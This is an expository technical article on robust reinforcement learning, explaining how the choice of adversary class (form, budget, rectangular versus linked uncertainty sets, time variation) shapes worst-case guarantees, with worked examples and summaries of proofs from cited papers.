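# Choice of adversary class and the guarantees of robust reinforcement learning

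## Policies, adversaries and what a worst-case guarantee covers

Robust reinforcement learning looks for decision rules that still work when the world differs from the model or simulator used to find them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers usually run this learning in simulation because mistakes on a real machine are expensive, but no simulator matches the machine exactly. Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even slight errors in mass or friction can decide whether a trained agent succeeds or fails. Researchers therefore imagine an opponent, called the adversary, that picks the errors to lower the agent's reward as far as it can, and they look for the decision rule that does best against it. The protection this rule offers depends on which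 errors the adversary was allowed to pick.

### The decision problem

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition kernel, which is the table of probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The agent's objective is the discounted return, the expected sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

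$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ the transition kernel, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

Policies differ in how much information they use, and Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, sort adversaries in the same way:

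- Stationary behaviour depends only on the current state and follows the same rule at every step.
- Markov behaviour depends on the current state and the time.
- History-dependent behaviour may depend on everything observed so far.

An example in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows why the kernel matters so much. It has a start state, a good state with a reward of 1, and a bad state with no reward. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and to the bad state otherwise. Action 2 swaps these probabilities. The good and bad states both lead back to the start, and the cycle repeats forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that reached the good state every time would collect a return of about 4.74. The agent should always take action 1 if $p$ is above one half and always take action 2 if it is below. An agent that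 misestimates $p$ can end up in the bad state on every cycle.

In practice, the nominal model is a kernel estimated from past records or built into a simulator. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, complained that practitioners usually treated this estimate as the truth, although the optimal policy can be quite sensitive to errors in it.

### The worst case over a class of adversaries

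The robust alternative is to solve a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\kappa\in K}\ R(\pi,\kappa)$$

$K$ is the adversary class, the set of all behaviours open to the adversary, and $\kappa$ is one of them. In the simplest case, the adversary picks one transition kernel and keeps it throughout, so $K$ is a set of kernels, called an uncertainty set. The formula takes each policy's lowest return over all members of $K$, then selects the policy whose lowest return is highest. Mathematicians write supremum and infimum instead of maximum and minimum because a best or worst member does not always exist. A policy's lowest return is its guarantee, since the agent gets at least that much against every member of $K$.

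As Iyengar describes it, the decision maker first commits to a policy, and the adversary observes that policy before choosing. The adversary, also commonly called "Nature", is a device for finding the minimum, and in most applications nobody believes in it literally.

In the three-state example, suppose we know only that $p$ is either 0 or 1. A stationary policy that takes action 1 with probability $x$ has a worst-case return of 4.74 times the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. The best stationary policy therefore picks action 1 with probability 1/2, which guarantees 2.37. (A history-dependent policy does better, since the first transition reveals $p$.) Now suppose that $p$ can be anywhere between 0.6 and 1. The best policy is always to take action 1, which guarantees 0.6 times 4.74, or about 2.84. This guarantee is higher because the second class rules out the low values of $p$, at which action 1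 usually leads to the bad state. If $p$ is actually 0, always taking action 1 returns 0, while the policy with $x = 1/2$ still returns 2.37.

When one class contains another, a general argument settles which guarantee can be higher. Suppose $K$ lies inside a larger class $K'$. Every move open to an adversary in $K$ is also open to one in $K'$, so for any policy $\pi$

$$\min_{\kappa\in K'}R(\pi,\kappa)\ \le\ \min_{\kappa\in K}R(\pi,\kappa).$$

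Because this holds for every policy, it also holds for the best ones, so the max-min value over $K'$ is no higher than the value over $K$. The two may be equal if the extra members do no more damage than the old ones. A guarantee over the larger class therefore carries over to the smaller class, but a guarantee over $K$ gives no bound against an adversary outside $K$. The return might barely change or it might collapse, and the calculation can't distinguish these cases. This is why Moos and colleagues call the adversary's domain the "dictating factor" in robust reinforcement learning.

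The containment argument is also useful in practice. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui wanted protection against a kernel that is unknown but fixed. The resulting game seemed hard to solve, so they solved an easier one in which the kernel may change at every step. A fixed kernel is a special case of a kernel that may change, so the worst case of the easier game is a safe bound on the worst case of the harder one.

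The largest available adversary class is not always the prudent choice, because the agent gives up some performance to prepare for every adversary in the class, whether or not the world contains anything like it. According to Wang and colleagues, a weak adversary may miss changes that the agent will really face, while an overly strong one makes the agent prepare for unrealistic scenarios and so behave too cautiously.

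The true kernel may lie outside $K$. Abraham Wald, who made worst-case reasoning a standard part of decision theory, assumed in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) that his class of probability distributions was "known to contain the true distribution". When the kernel is estimated, we can only have a degree of confidence that the set contains the true one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), an earlier paper with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, therefore uses an observation history to build an uncertainty set that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the best worst case over that set. Whenever the true kernel is in the set, the true return cannot be below the minimum over the set, so a 95% confidence set yields a guarantee that holds with probability at least 95%.

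The 95% figure, as Grand-Clément states the result, assumes that the data come from one constant kernel and that the policy then faces the same kernel. If a bearing wears out after the engineers have collected their data, the figure no longer applies. More data from before the wear would shrink the region but would not account for the change.

### Form and budget

An adversary class has a form and a budget. The form specifies which part of the system the adversary may alter, whether its choices in different states depend on each other, whether it may change its behaviour over time, and what it sees before it acts. The budget, often a radius, limits how far the adversary may go within that form and measures its strength. For instance, one uncertainty set in Grand-Clément's notes contains every kernel whose entries all lie within $\epsilon$ of the estimated ones. Its form allows errors in any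 entry, in either direction, and its budget is $\epsilon$. When one class contains another, the larger class is more expressive.

An invented example shows why it is worth keeping form and budget apart. Let a robot's policy, A, have a return of

$$10-|m|-20\,|f|,$$

where $m$ is the error in the simulator's value for the robot's mass and $f$ the error in its value for friction. Suppose the adversary may alter only the mass. With a radius of 2, the guarantee is 8. Doubling the radius to 4 lowers the guarantee to 6, and an engineer might feel that the policy has now passed a severe test. Yet a friction error of 0.5, with the mass exactly right, brings the return to 0. No radius for the mass error would have revealed this, because friction is not in the class at any radius.

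The same problem affects the choice of policy as well as its worst-case guarantee. A more cautious policy, B, has a return of $7-|m|-2|f|$. Its return is 3 points lower when the simulator is right, but it is far less sensitive to friction.

| What the adversary may alter | Guarantee of A | Guarantee of B |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, by up to 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Mass, by up to 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Friction, by up to 0.1 | 8 | 6.8 |
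| Friction, by up to 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Mass by up to 2 and friction by up to 0.5 | −2 | 4 |

Against an adversary that alters only mass, policy A beats policy B by 3 points at every budget. Raising that budget therefore worsens the guarantee but never leads the engineer to choose B, the policy that withstands changes in friction. Letting the adversary alter friction does lead to B, provided the friction budget is large enough.

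When the class includes friction, A has the better guarantee up to a friction error of one sixth, and B has the better guarantee beyond that. The example shows that a larger budget cannot make up for a missing direction, but once the class includes that direction, the budget can decide which policy has the better guarantee. It does not show that form matters more than size in general.

Even this approach cannot fully separate strength from expressiveness when the adversary's set extends in every direction. Suppose the adversary may choose any pair of errors with $m^2+f^2\le r^2$, a disc of radius $r$. The guarantee of policy A is then about $10-20r$, which is roughly 5 at a radius of 0.25 and roughly 0 at 0.5. The larger disc contains the friction error of 0.5 and the smaller one does not, so the increase in strength also admits new errors of the damaging kind. Similarly, enlarging a ball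 of transition kernels that spans every direction around the nominal model admits kernels that the smaller ball excluded, which makes the adversary more expressive as well as stronger.

Form still matters however large the ball is. An engineer who wants to cover a mass error of 4 with a disc must use a radius of 4, which also admits a friction error of 4 and lowers the guarantee of A to about −70. Stretching the disc into an ellipse would avoid this, but the engineer would then have to decide how much friction error goes with how much mass error, which is a decision about shape. The units alone can change the answer, because the same disc describes a different set of errors if friction is measured in hundredths. Enlarging the ball also cannot add adversaries that lie outside the space it is defined in. For example, a ball of fixed kernels, however large, contains no adversary that switches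 kernels halfway through a run.

### Robust optimisation and adversarial training

There are two main ways of obtaining a robust policy, and they have different ancestors.

Robust optimisation means computing the policy with the best worst case over a stated uncertainty set. It derives from Wald's maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. Wald thought this reasonable when the decision maker has no probabilities to attach to the possibilities, and he used theorems about two-person zero-sum games to prove that solutions exist under rather weak conditions. By design, the rule ignores everything about an option except its worst outcome. *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, by Sniedovich, gives an example in which one option has payoffs of 5, 4, 4, 6 and 9 across five scenarios and another has payoffs of 8, 8, 3, 7 and 5. The rule selects the first because its worst payoff is 4 rather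 than 3, although the second has the higher payoff in three of the five scenarios. According to Sniedovich, Wald's rule nonetheless dominates modern robust optimisation.

Work on Markov decision processes with uncertain kernels goes back at least to 1973, but it long had limited practical use. Iyengar notes that the early methods took at least ten times as much computation as the ordinary problem, and that their inventors did not discuss how to construct the uncertainty set. This changed in 2005 with journal articles by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui (*Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*). Both approaches build the set from data as a confidence region and find the policy by a recursion over states that solves a small worst-case problem for each state and action. In their shorter paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui put the extra computation over the ordinary,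 non-robust method at no more than a logarithmic factor, which they describe as practically nothing.

The recursion requires that the adversary's choice in one state not restrict its choices in the others. Iyengar warned that this model of the adversary is not always appropriate, but it is hard to do without. Grand-Clément shows that for an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The form of the adversary in a published guarantee therefore often reflects computational limits as well as the threats that concerned the researchers.

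Adversarial training trains an agent together with, or against, a learned adversary. The idea comes partly from work on games. Moos and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Michael Littman trained agents to play a simple two-player soccer game on a grid. Some agents used standard learning, and others assumed an opponent that always makes the most damaging move. Littman then froze the agents and trained a new challenger against each. The standard learners won no games, while the worst-case learners won about 35%. Neither result is a guarantee, but the gap shows how much a frozen policy can lose to an opponent trained specifically against it.

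The other part comes from robust control, specifically $H_\infty$ control, which limits how strongly a system amplifies disturbances. Its central idea is that an error in the model acts like an outside disturbance. If a controlled system amplifies disturbances by at most a factor $g$, it stays stable under every stable modelling error whose own amplification is below $1/g$. Morimoto and Doya brought this idea into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper that they expanded for a journal in 2005. They trained an actor to control a pendulum alongside a disturber that pushed against it. The disturber had no fixed limit on its pushes, but it received a penalty that grew with the square of each push.

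Both the robust agent and a standard one learned to swing up a pendulum that weighed 1 kg and had a friction coefficient of 0.01. The standard agent needed fewer swings. But when Morimoto and Doya raised the weight to 3 kg and the coefficient to 0.3, only the robust agent still succeeded.

The equation of motion mostly explains how this result fits the containment argument, even though the adversary only ever pushed and never changed mass or friction. Raising the friction coefficient by 0.29 has exactly the same effect as adding a torque of 0.29 times the pendulum's angular speed, directed against the motion, and the adversary could have applied that torque. An adversary class can thus cover errors that nobody listed when defining it, provided some member of the class reproduces their effect. In a simplified linear version of the task, the learned controller nearly matched the one that $H_\infty$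 theory prescribes, so the theory's bound is at least a good guide there. The paper offers no proof for the full swing-up task, and the trial covered only one altered pendulum, so a different combination of weight and friction might have defeated the robust agent too.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied the same idea to deep neural networks, again treating modelling errors and differences between training and test conditions as extra forces on the system. This made it possible to train against an adversary in simulators too complicated to compute the inner minimum of the max-min problem. However, the learned adversary is only one member of its class, and perhaps not the worst one. The agent's return against it is therefore at or above the true worst-case return, and a fragile policy can appear robust if the adversary is weak.

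## Whether the adversary's choices in different states are linked

A robot's mass may be uncertain, but it is the same in every state. If the adversary makes the robot heavier on a slope, it is heavier on the flat too, so one choice of mass fixes the transition probabilities everywhere. Most algorithms for robust optimisation assume a freer adversary, which could make the robot heavy on the slope and light on the flat. The range of masses is the same, but the freer adversary has many more transition kernels to choose from. This can lower the guarantee and change which policy is best.

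### Rectangular and linked sets

Wang and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with a shop that has to decide how much stock to order. The shop has $I_t$ units on day $t$, orders $a_t$ more and then faces a random demand $D_t$, so the next day it has

$$I_{t+1}=\max(I_t+a_t-D_t,\ 0).$$

The stock level is the state and the order is the action. The adversary controls the probability distribution of demand, which determines the transition kernel.

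Suppose the adversary may choose a different distribution for each stock level but may not react to the order. The uncertainty set is then s-rectangular: the adversary chooses independently in each state, though within a state its choices for different actions may depend on each other. An sa-rectangular set goes further and allows an independent choice for each pair of state and action. Demand can then fall whenever the shop orders a lot and rise whenever it orders little. Customers rarely know what a shop has just ordered, and Wang and colleagues consider the s-rectangular set more natural here. If demand has one unknown distribution whatever the stock level, the choice at one level fixes the choice at all the others, and the set is linked. (Much of the literature calls such sets non-rectangular.)

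In symbols, let $\mathcal{P}$ be the uncertainty set. It is s-rectangular or sa-rectangular, respectively, if it has the form

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_s\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}.$$

$\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the adversary's options for all the transitions out of state $s$, and $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains its options for those that follow action $a$ in that state. The product sign means that the adversary can choose any combination of these options. Such sets are called rectangular because a rectangle, unlike its diagonal, contains every pairing of a permitted x-coordinate with a permitted y-coordinate. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

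The distinction is easy to overlook when an engineer defines the set by distance from the nominal model, because the same distance measure and radius can be used for all three kinds of set. A separate limit for each state-action pair gives an sa-rectangular set. A limit on the combined distance over all actions in a state gives an s-rectangular set. A single limit on the total distance over all states gives a linked set, because a large error in one state leaves less room for errors in others.

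The sa-rectangular form is sometimes the realistic one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a junction, where turning left, turning right and going straight lead to quite different surroundings. We can then learn little about the other roads from an error in the model of one.

We can make any linked set rectangular by collecting the options it contains for each state and allowing every combination of them. The result, called the s-rectangular extension, is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original. Doing the same for each pair of state and action gives the sa-rectangular extension, which is at least as large. By the containment argument, a guarantee over either extension also holds over the linked set, but it may be lower than necessary.

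### The robust Bellman equation

Rectangular sets owe their popularity to the method that they make possible. In an ordinary decision process, an algorithm can find the best policy by dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. The basic step takes a policy $\pi$, a kernel $P$ and a guess $v$ at the value of every state, and computes

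$$T^{\pi,P}v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\, v(s')\bigr].$$

This is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$, follows $\pi$ for one step and then stops with a final reward of $v(s')$. The true values of $\pi$ under $P$ are the ones this calculation leaves unchanged.

To make the step robust, the agent chooses its action probabilities in each state to do as well as possible against the worst kernel:

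$$v(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ T^{\pi,P}v(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s.$$

This is the robust Bellman equation, whose right-hand side we write as $Tv$. The value iteration algorithm starts from any guess $v$, replaces it with $Tv$, and repeats.

The repetition converges because $T$ is a contraction. Suppose two guesses $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. For any policy and kernel, the basic step averages the next state's value, using probabilities that add up to 1, and multiplies the average by $\gamma$. The two results therefore differ by at most $\gamma d$. Taking the minimum over kernels cannot widen this gap, and neither can taking the maximum over policies, so

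$$\max_s|Tv(s)-Tw(s)|\ \le\ \gamma\,\max_s|v(s)-w(s)|.$$

So the equation has exactly one solution, $v^*$, and each round multiplies the guess's distance from it by at most $\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 rounds reduce that distance at least a hundredfold.

This argument does not require a rectangular set. Grand-Clément points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the equation has a unique solution for any closed uncertainty set, linked or not. But the equation takes the minimum separately in each state, so the worst kernel can differ from state to state. If the set is linked, it may not contain a single kernel that combines these choices, and the solution may not be the max-min return.

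The solution is correct for an s-rectangular set because, once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces a Markov decision process of its own with the same states. Its action in state $s$ is an option from $\mathcal{P}_s$, its reward is minus the agent's expected reward, and the next state depends on both the agent's policy and the chosen option. A stationary policy for the adversary selects one option per state. Because the set is a product, these selections are exactly the kernels in $\mathcal{P}$. By the standard theory of Markov decision processes, a single kernel is therefore worst for the agent from every starting state, and dynamic programming finds it. This reasoning fails for a linked set because some selections of one option per state are not kernels that the adversary may use.

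To optimise the agent's policy as well, Grand-Clément assumes that the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The agent and the adversary then play a small zero-sum game in each state, with a payoff that is linear in each player's choice. By a minimax theorem, neither side gains by choosing second. Combining the solutions for all states gives a policy $\pi^*$ and a kernel $P^*$ that are best responses to each other. Against $P^*$ alone, the agent faces an ordinary decision process, in which remembering the past is no advantage. No policy can therefore earn more against $P^*$ than $\pi^*$ does, and what $\pi^*$ earns there is its guarantee. So $\pi^*$ has the best guarantee of all policies, including history-dependent ones, from every starting state.

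The convexity assumption matters. In the earlier three-state example, where $p$ is either 0 or 1, the best stationary policy guarantees 2.37. A history-dependent policy can guarantee about 4.29 by choosing at random once, observing which state it reaches, and then going to the good state on every later cycle. If $p$ may instead take any value from 0 to 1, no policy can guarantee more than 2.37, because the adversary can set $p$ to 1/2. Both actions then have the same effect, so the agent has nothing useful to learn. The two sets have the same extreme values of $p$, so the drop of about 1.92 in the guarantee comes from adding the intermediate values.

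### Why some robust policies randomise

With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can minimise the payoff of each action separately. The robust Bellman equation then simplifies to

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P(\cdot|s,a)\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr].$$

Each action has one worst-case value, which does not depend on how often the agent takes that action. Mixing actions gives a weighted average of these values, which never exceeds the largest of them, so the agent can always take the action with the largest value. The adversary does not need to know the policy to find these worst-case values, so the argument also works when the set is not convex.

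An s-rectangular adversary may have to make one choice that applies to several actions, and the agent can exploit this. Suppose the shop has 10 units and can order 0 or 10 more, and demand is 0 or 10. Only this one day counts, and the shop earns a reward of 1 if it ends the day with exactly 10 units and 0 otherwise. It therefore earns the reward only if its order equals demand.

If demand can react to the order, the adversary can make any order fail, so every policy has a guarantee of 0. If demand cannot react, a shop that always places the same order still has a guarantee of 0, because the adversary knows the policy. But a shop that chooses its order by tossing a fair coin succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever the distribution of demand, because the adversary has to set that distribution without knowing the result of the toss.

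The best probabilities can be more complicated than 1/2. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the best policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 0.73, and guarantees about 0.85, while always taking the same action guarantees 0. In each state, the agent needs to mix at most one more action than the number of dimensions in which the adversary can vary the transitions there. The shop's adversary varies only one number, the probability that demand is 10, so mixing two order sizes would be enough even if the shop could choose among a hundred.

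Wang and colleagues note that randomising may be illegal or unethical in medicine, where the actions are treatments. Without randomisation, an s-rectangular set loses much of its benefit. A stationary policy that always takes the same action in a given state uses only the transitions for that action. The adversary can choose the worst of these and ignore the effect on the other actions, so the policy has the same guarantee as it would over the sa-rectangular extension.

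### One parameter in two states

An example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how much a link between states can matter. Only two states are relevant, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and the agent starts in each with probability 1/2. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts. A single number $p$ between 0 and 1 sets the transition probabilities out of both states, and the expected rewards are as follows.

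| State | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $1-p$ | $-1$ |
| $s_1$ | $0$ | $2p-1$ |

Let $x$ be the probability that the agent takes action 1 in $s_0$, and $y$ the probability that it takes action 1 in $s_1$. Its return is

$$R=\tfrac12\bigl[x(1-p)-(1-x)+(1-y)(2p-1)\bigr].$$

In $s_0$, action 1 is better for every $p$, so the agent should set $x=1$. In $s_1$, action 1 is safe and action 2 is a bet that $p$ exceeds 1/2. That bet looks unattractive in isolation, since the adversary could set $p$ to 0. But a low $p$ is good for the agent in $s_0$. With $y=1/2$, the two effects cancel exactly:

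$$R=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-p)+\tfrac12(2p-1)\bigr]=\tfrac14\qquad\text{for every }p.$$

The agent has hedged. It cannot do better than this, because no policy has a return above 1/4 when $p=1/2$.

If the adversary can choose $p$ separately in the two states, it sets $p=1$ in $s_0$, where a high value does harm, and $p=0$ in $s_1$, where a low value does. The hedging policy, with $x=1$ and $y=1/2$, then earns 0 in $s_0$ and $-1/2$ in $s_1$, for a return of $-1/4$. The best policy against this adversary instead always takes the safe action in $s_1$ ($x=y=1$) and guarantees a return of 0.

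In both versions, $p$ ranges from 0 to 1. They differ only in the link, which changes both the guarantee and the choice of policy. To compare the link's effect with the budget's, we can restrict $p$ to within $\delta$ of 1/2 and calculate the best guarantee for several values of $\delta$.

| Range of $p$ | Best guarantee, one shared $p$ | Best guarantee, separate $p$ in each state |
|---|---|---|
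| 0.5 only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

With a shared $p$, the guarantee is 0.25 whatever the budget, because the hedge works at every value of $p$. With separate values, the best guarantee is $1/4-\delta/2$, which reaches 0.25 only when there is no uncertainty. The hedge cancels the uncertainty exactly in this example, but in most problems an agent can hedge only partly, and a larger range of $p$ would lower both guarantees.

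The rewards also matter, because removing the link strengthens the adversary only if different states have different worst cases. Suppose action 2 in $s_1$ earned $1-2p$ instead of $2p-1$. A high $p$ would then be bad for the agent in both states, so an adversary with one shared $p$ would set it to 1 and do as much damage as an adversary with two separate values. The best guarantee would be 0 either way.

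The shared $p$ also means that no single policy is optimal for every starting distribution, even among history-dependent policies. If the agent is certain to start in $s_1$, the adversary responds to any use of action 2 there by setting $p=0$, so the agent must set $y=1$. If the start is random, the agent must set $y=1/2$, even though it still knows that it is in $s_1$ when it acts. The two answers differ because the guarantee for a random start averages over both starting states before taking the worst $p$. An agent that recalculated its worst case after starting in $s_1$ would therefore switch from $y=1/2$ to $y=1$.

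### Which sets the Bellman equation solves correctly

In the shared-parameter example, the robust Bellman equation gives a value of 0 in each state and hence a return of 0, although the agent can guarantee 1/4. The equation has in effect solved the problem for the rectangular extension. Grand-Clément proves that such errors are unavoidable for linked sets unless we restrict the problems that we want to solve. His theorem concerns the convex hull of the uncertainty set, $\mathrm{conv}(\mathcal{P})$, which consists of all weighted averages of its members. For a closed set $\mathcal{P}$, the equality

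$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathrm{conv}(\mathcal{P})}R(\pi,P)=\sum_s\mu(s)\,v^*(s)$$

holds for all rewards, all starting distributions $\mu$ and all discount factors from 0 up to but not including 1 exactly when $\mathrm{conv}(\mathcal{P})$ is s-rectangular.

We have already seen why the equality holds for a rectangular hull. The proof of the converse goes through a condition called simultaneous solvability. Take any table of numbers $U(s,a,s')$ and, for each state separately, look for the kernels in $\mathcal{P}$ that minimise

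$$\sum_a\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,U(s,a,s').$$

The condition requires that, for every table $U$, at least one kernel achieve the minimum in all states at once.

If the Bellman equation is always right, it must be right when the discount factor is 0 and every state is equally likely to be the start. Subtracting a suitable constant for each state-action pair turns $U$ into rewards for which the agent does best by taking all actions equally often. The Bellman solution is then the average of the states' minima, where each state may use a different kernel, while the true worst case must use the same kernel in every state. The two can be equal only if one kernel attains all the minima, as the condition requires.

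If the hull were smaller than its rectangular extension, a plane would separate some kernel in the extension from the hull. That plane corresponds to a table $U$ with a lower minimum over the extension than over the hull. But if one kernel in the set minimises in all states at once, combining kernels from different states cannot lower the minimum. The hull and its extension must therefore be the same set.

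With the shared parameter, the possible pairs of values for $s_0$ and $s_1$ form the diagonal of a square, and the rectangular extension is the whole square. A table can have its minimum at the corner $(1,0)$, where $p$ is high in $s_0$ and low in $s_1$, and this corner is not on the diagonal.

The theorem has to refer to the convex hull because some members of a set do not affect these minima. Grand-Clément gives the example of the four corners of a square together with its centre. These five points are not a product set, because they leave out the midpoints of the sides, which combine one coordinate of the centre with one coordinate of a corner. But every linear function attains its minimum over the five points at a corner, so adding the centre changes no minimum and the condition still holds.

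*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) had already used simultaneous solvability to reach a similar conclusion, that only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are compatible with dynamic programming in full generality. It also gives a weaker condition for problems where the reward does not depend on the next state.

Another theorem of Grand-Clément's covers closed, convex uncertainty sets in problems with at least two states and two actions. Such a set is s-rectangular if and only if, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is optimal from every starting distribution. The shared-parameter example is one linked set without this property, and the theorem implies that for every closed, convex linked set there are rewards and a discount factor for which no such policy exists.

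The proof of this direction constructs the rewards. If a convex set is linked, simultaneous solvability fails for some table $U$. With a random start, the adversary must then compromise on a kernel $P^*$ that is not the worst possible in some state $\bar s$. If the agent is certain to start in $\bar s$, the adversary can use a more damaging kernel $P'$. Suppose, for contradiction, that some policy is always optimal from both starts. Then it must be a best response to both $P^*$ and $P'$.

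Grand-Clément uses a fixed-point theorem to find rewards for which this policy takes every action with positive probability. An agent does this only if all the actions earn the same, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones. The rewards are the entries of $U$ divided by the policy's action probabilities, so the actions in $\bar s$ earn the same only if their expected $U$-values are proportional to those probabilities. This must hold under both $P^*$ and $P'$, so the two lists of expected $U$-values must be proportional to each other. But the proof uses a $U$ for which they are not, and this contradiction rules out the policy.

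Similarly, a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state exists for all rewards and discount factors exactly when the convex hull of the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. If the hull is only s-rectangular, then for some rewards a randomised policy does better than any deterministic one, as in the shop example.

All of these theorems require success on every possible reward. An engineer usually has only one reward function, and a linked set may cause no trouble for that function, as the variant with $1-2p$ shows. The theorems rule out a general method based on the robust Bellman equation, but special methods may still work on restricted problems.

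### Why linked sets are hard to compute with

It is unlikely that any efficient method could replace the Bellman equation and handle every linked set, because evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard, as mentioned earlier. Grand-Clément proves this hardness by adapting an argument by Joel Goh and coauthors, which relies on the problem of deciding whether a map of $n$ towns joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Such a trip is called a Hamiltonian cycle, and no known algorithm finds one quickly on every large map.

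The proof turns the map into a robust decision problem. Each town is a state, and the agent has a single action, so there is only one policy to evaluate. The agent starts in a home town and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road out of a town. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, as always, and so must those on the roads into each town. The second requirement links the states, because raising the probability of reaching a town from one neighbour leaves less for the others.

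The adversary wants to keep the agent away from home for as long as possible. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps between one visit home and the next. Adding up the discounted rewards of all the visits gives

$$R=1+\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]+\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]}.$$

The restriction on arrivals forces the agent to spend equal shares of its time, in the long run, in all the towns that it keeps visiting. It therefore returns home after at most $n$ steps on average. Since $\gamma^\tau$ is a convex function of $\tau$, its average is at least $\gamma$ raised to the average of $\tau$, and so at least $\gamma^n$. This gives

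$$R\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

If the map has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can send the agent round it, and the return equals this bound. Conversely, the return equals the bound only if the agent always takes exactly $n$ steps to get home. By Birkhoff's theorem, the adversary's probabilities are then a weighted average of fixed routes, in which each town leads to exactly one town, possibly itself, and no two towns lead to the same one. In each of these routes, the loop through the home town must contain all $n$ towns, since a shorter loop would sometimes bring the agent home early, so the loop is a Hamiltonian cycle. An algorithm that quickly decides whether the worst-case return is as low as $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ could therefore also quickly decide whether the map has a Hamiltonian cycle.

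The uncertainty set in this proof is convex and described by simple linear constraints. The difficulty comes from the link between the adversary's choices in different towns. With four towns, roads in both directions between every pair, and a discount factor of 0.9, the adversary's best option is a tour of all four towns, which gives a return of about 2.91. In the rectangular extension, the adversary may choose the roads out of each town independently. It can then send the agent from home to a second town and keep it moving between that town and a third forever. The return falls to 1, the reward for the first moment at home. Dynamic programming finds this value easily on any map, but the value is little more than a third of the true worst case and doesn't show whether a tour exists.

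Evaluating a policy is easy when the uncertainty set is a short list of kernels, because a computer can try each one. But Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, prove that finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy can be NP-hard for a finite set of kernels. They also refute the claim, made in several earlier papers, that projected subgradient descent finds a nearly optimal policy for any closed uncertainty set in a reasonable number of steps. This method repeatedly adjusts the policy a little to reduce its cost under the currently worst kernel.

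The counterexample of Kitamura and colleagues has three states, two actions and only two kernels. Always taking action 1 has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking action 2 has a worst-case cost of 0.505. But every small change to the second policy increases its worst-case cost, so the method stays near that policy if it starts there and takes small steps. Kitamura and colleagues show that the method does work for sa-rectangular sets. They list the s-rectangular case as an open problem, although dynamic programming can already solve it when the set is convex.

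Assuming a link that does not exist can leave the agent with $-1/4$ instead of the guaranteed 1/4, whereas ignoring a real link loses the agent at most a valuable hedge. An engineer who is sure the link exists can look for a partly linked set that is structured enough for computation, or accept the extension's lower guarantee.

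## Whether the adversary may change over time, and what it sees

A rectangular uncertainty set lets the adversary make a robot heavy on a slope and light on the flat. An adversary that must use the same mass in every state can do the same damage if it can change that mass during the run, by switching when the robot leaves the slope. Tying the adversary's choices together across states therefore helps the agent only if there are also limits on when the adversary can change its choice or what it knows when it chooses. These limits matter even when the choices aren't tied together, because an agent can learn about an adversary that stays the same.

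### Learning which kernel is in force

In the earlier three-state example, where $p$ is either 0 or 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, tossing a coin on every cycle guarantees 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin only on the first cycle, then sticks with the action that cycle shows to be right, guarantees 4.29 if the kernel is fixed.

Most of the learner's return comes after the first cycle, which is worth $0.9\times\tfrac12=0.45$ on average. The later cycles all succeed and add $0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots\approx3.84$. No policy guarantees a higher return, because any first action fails under one of the two kernels.

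Now suppose that the adversary switches to the other kernel after the first cycle. What the agent learned is no longer true, and acting on it leads to the bad state in every later cycle, so the return is only 0.45. The adversary doesn't have to watch the agent, because it knows from the policy that the agent will keep acting on the first result.

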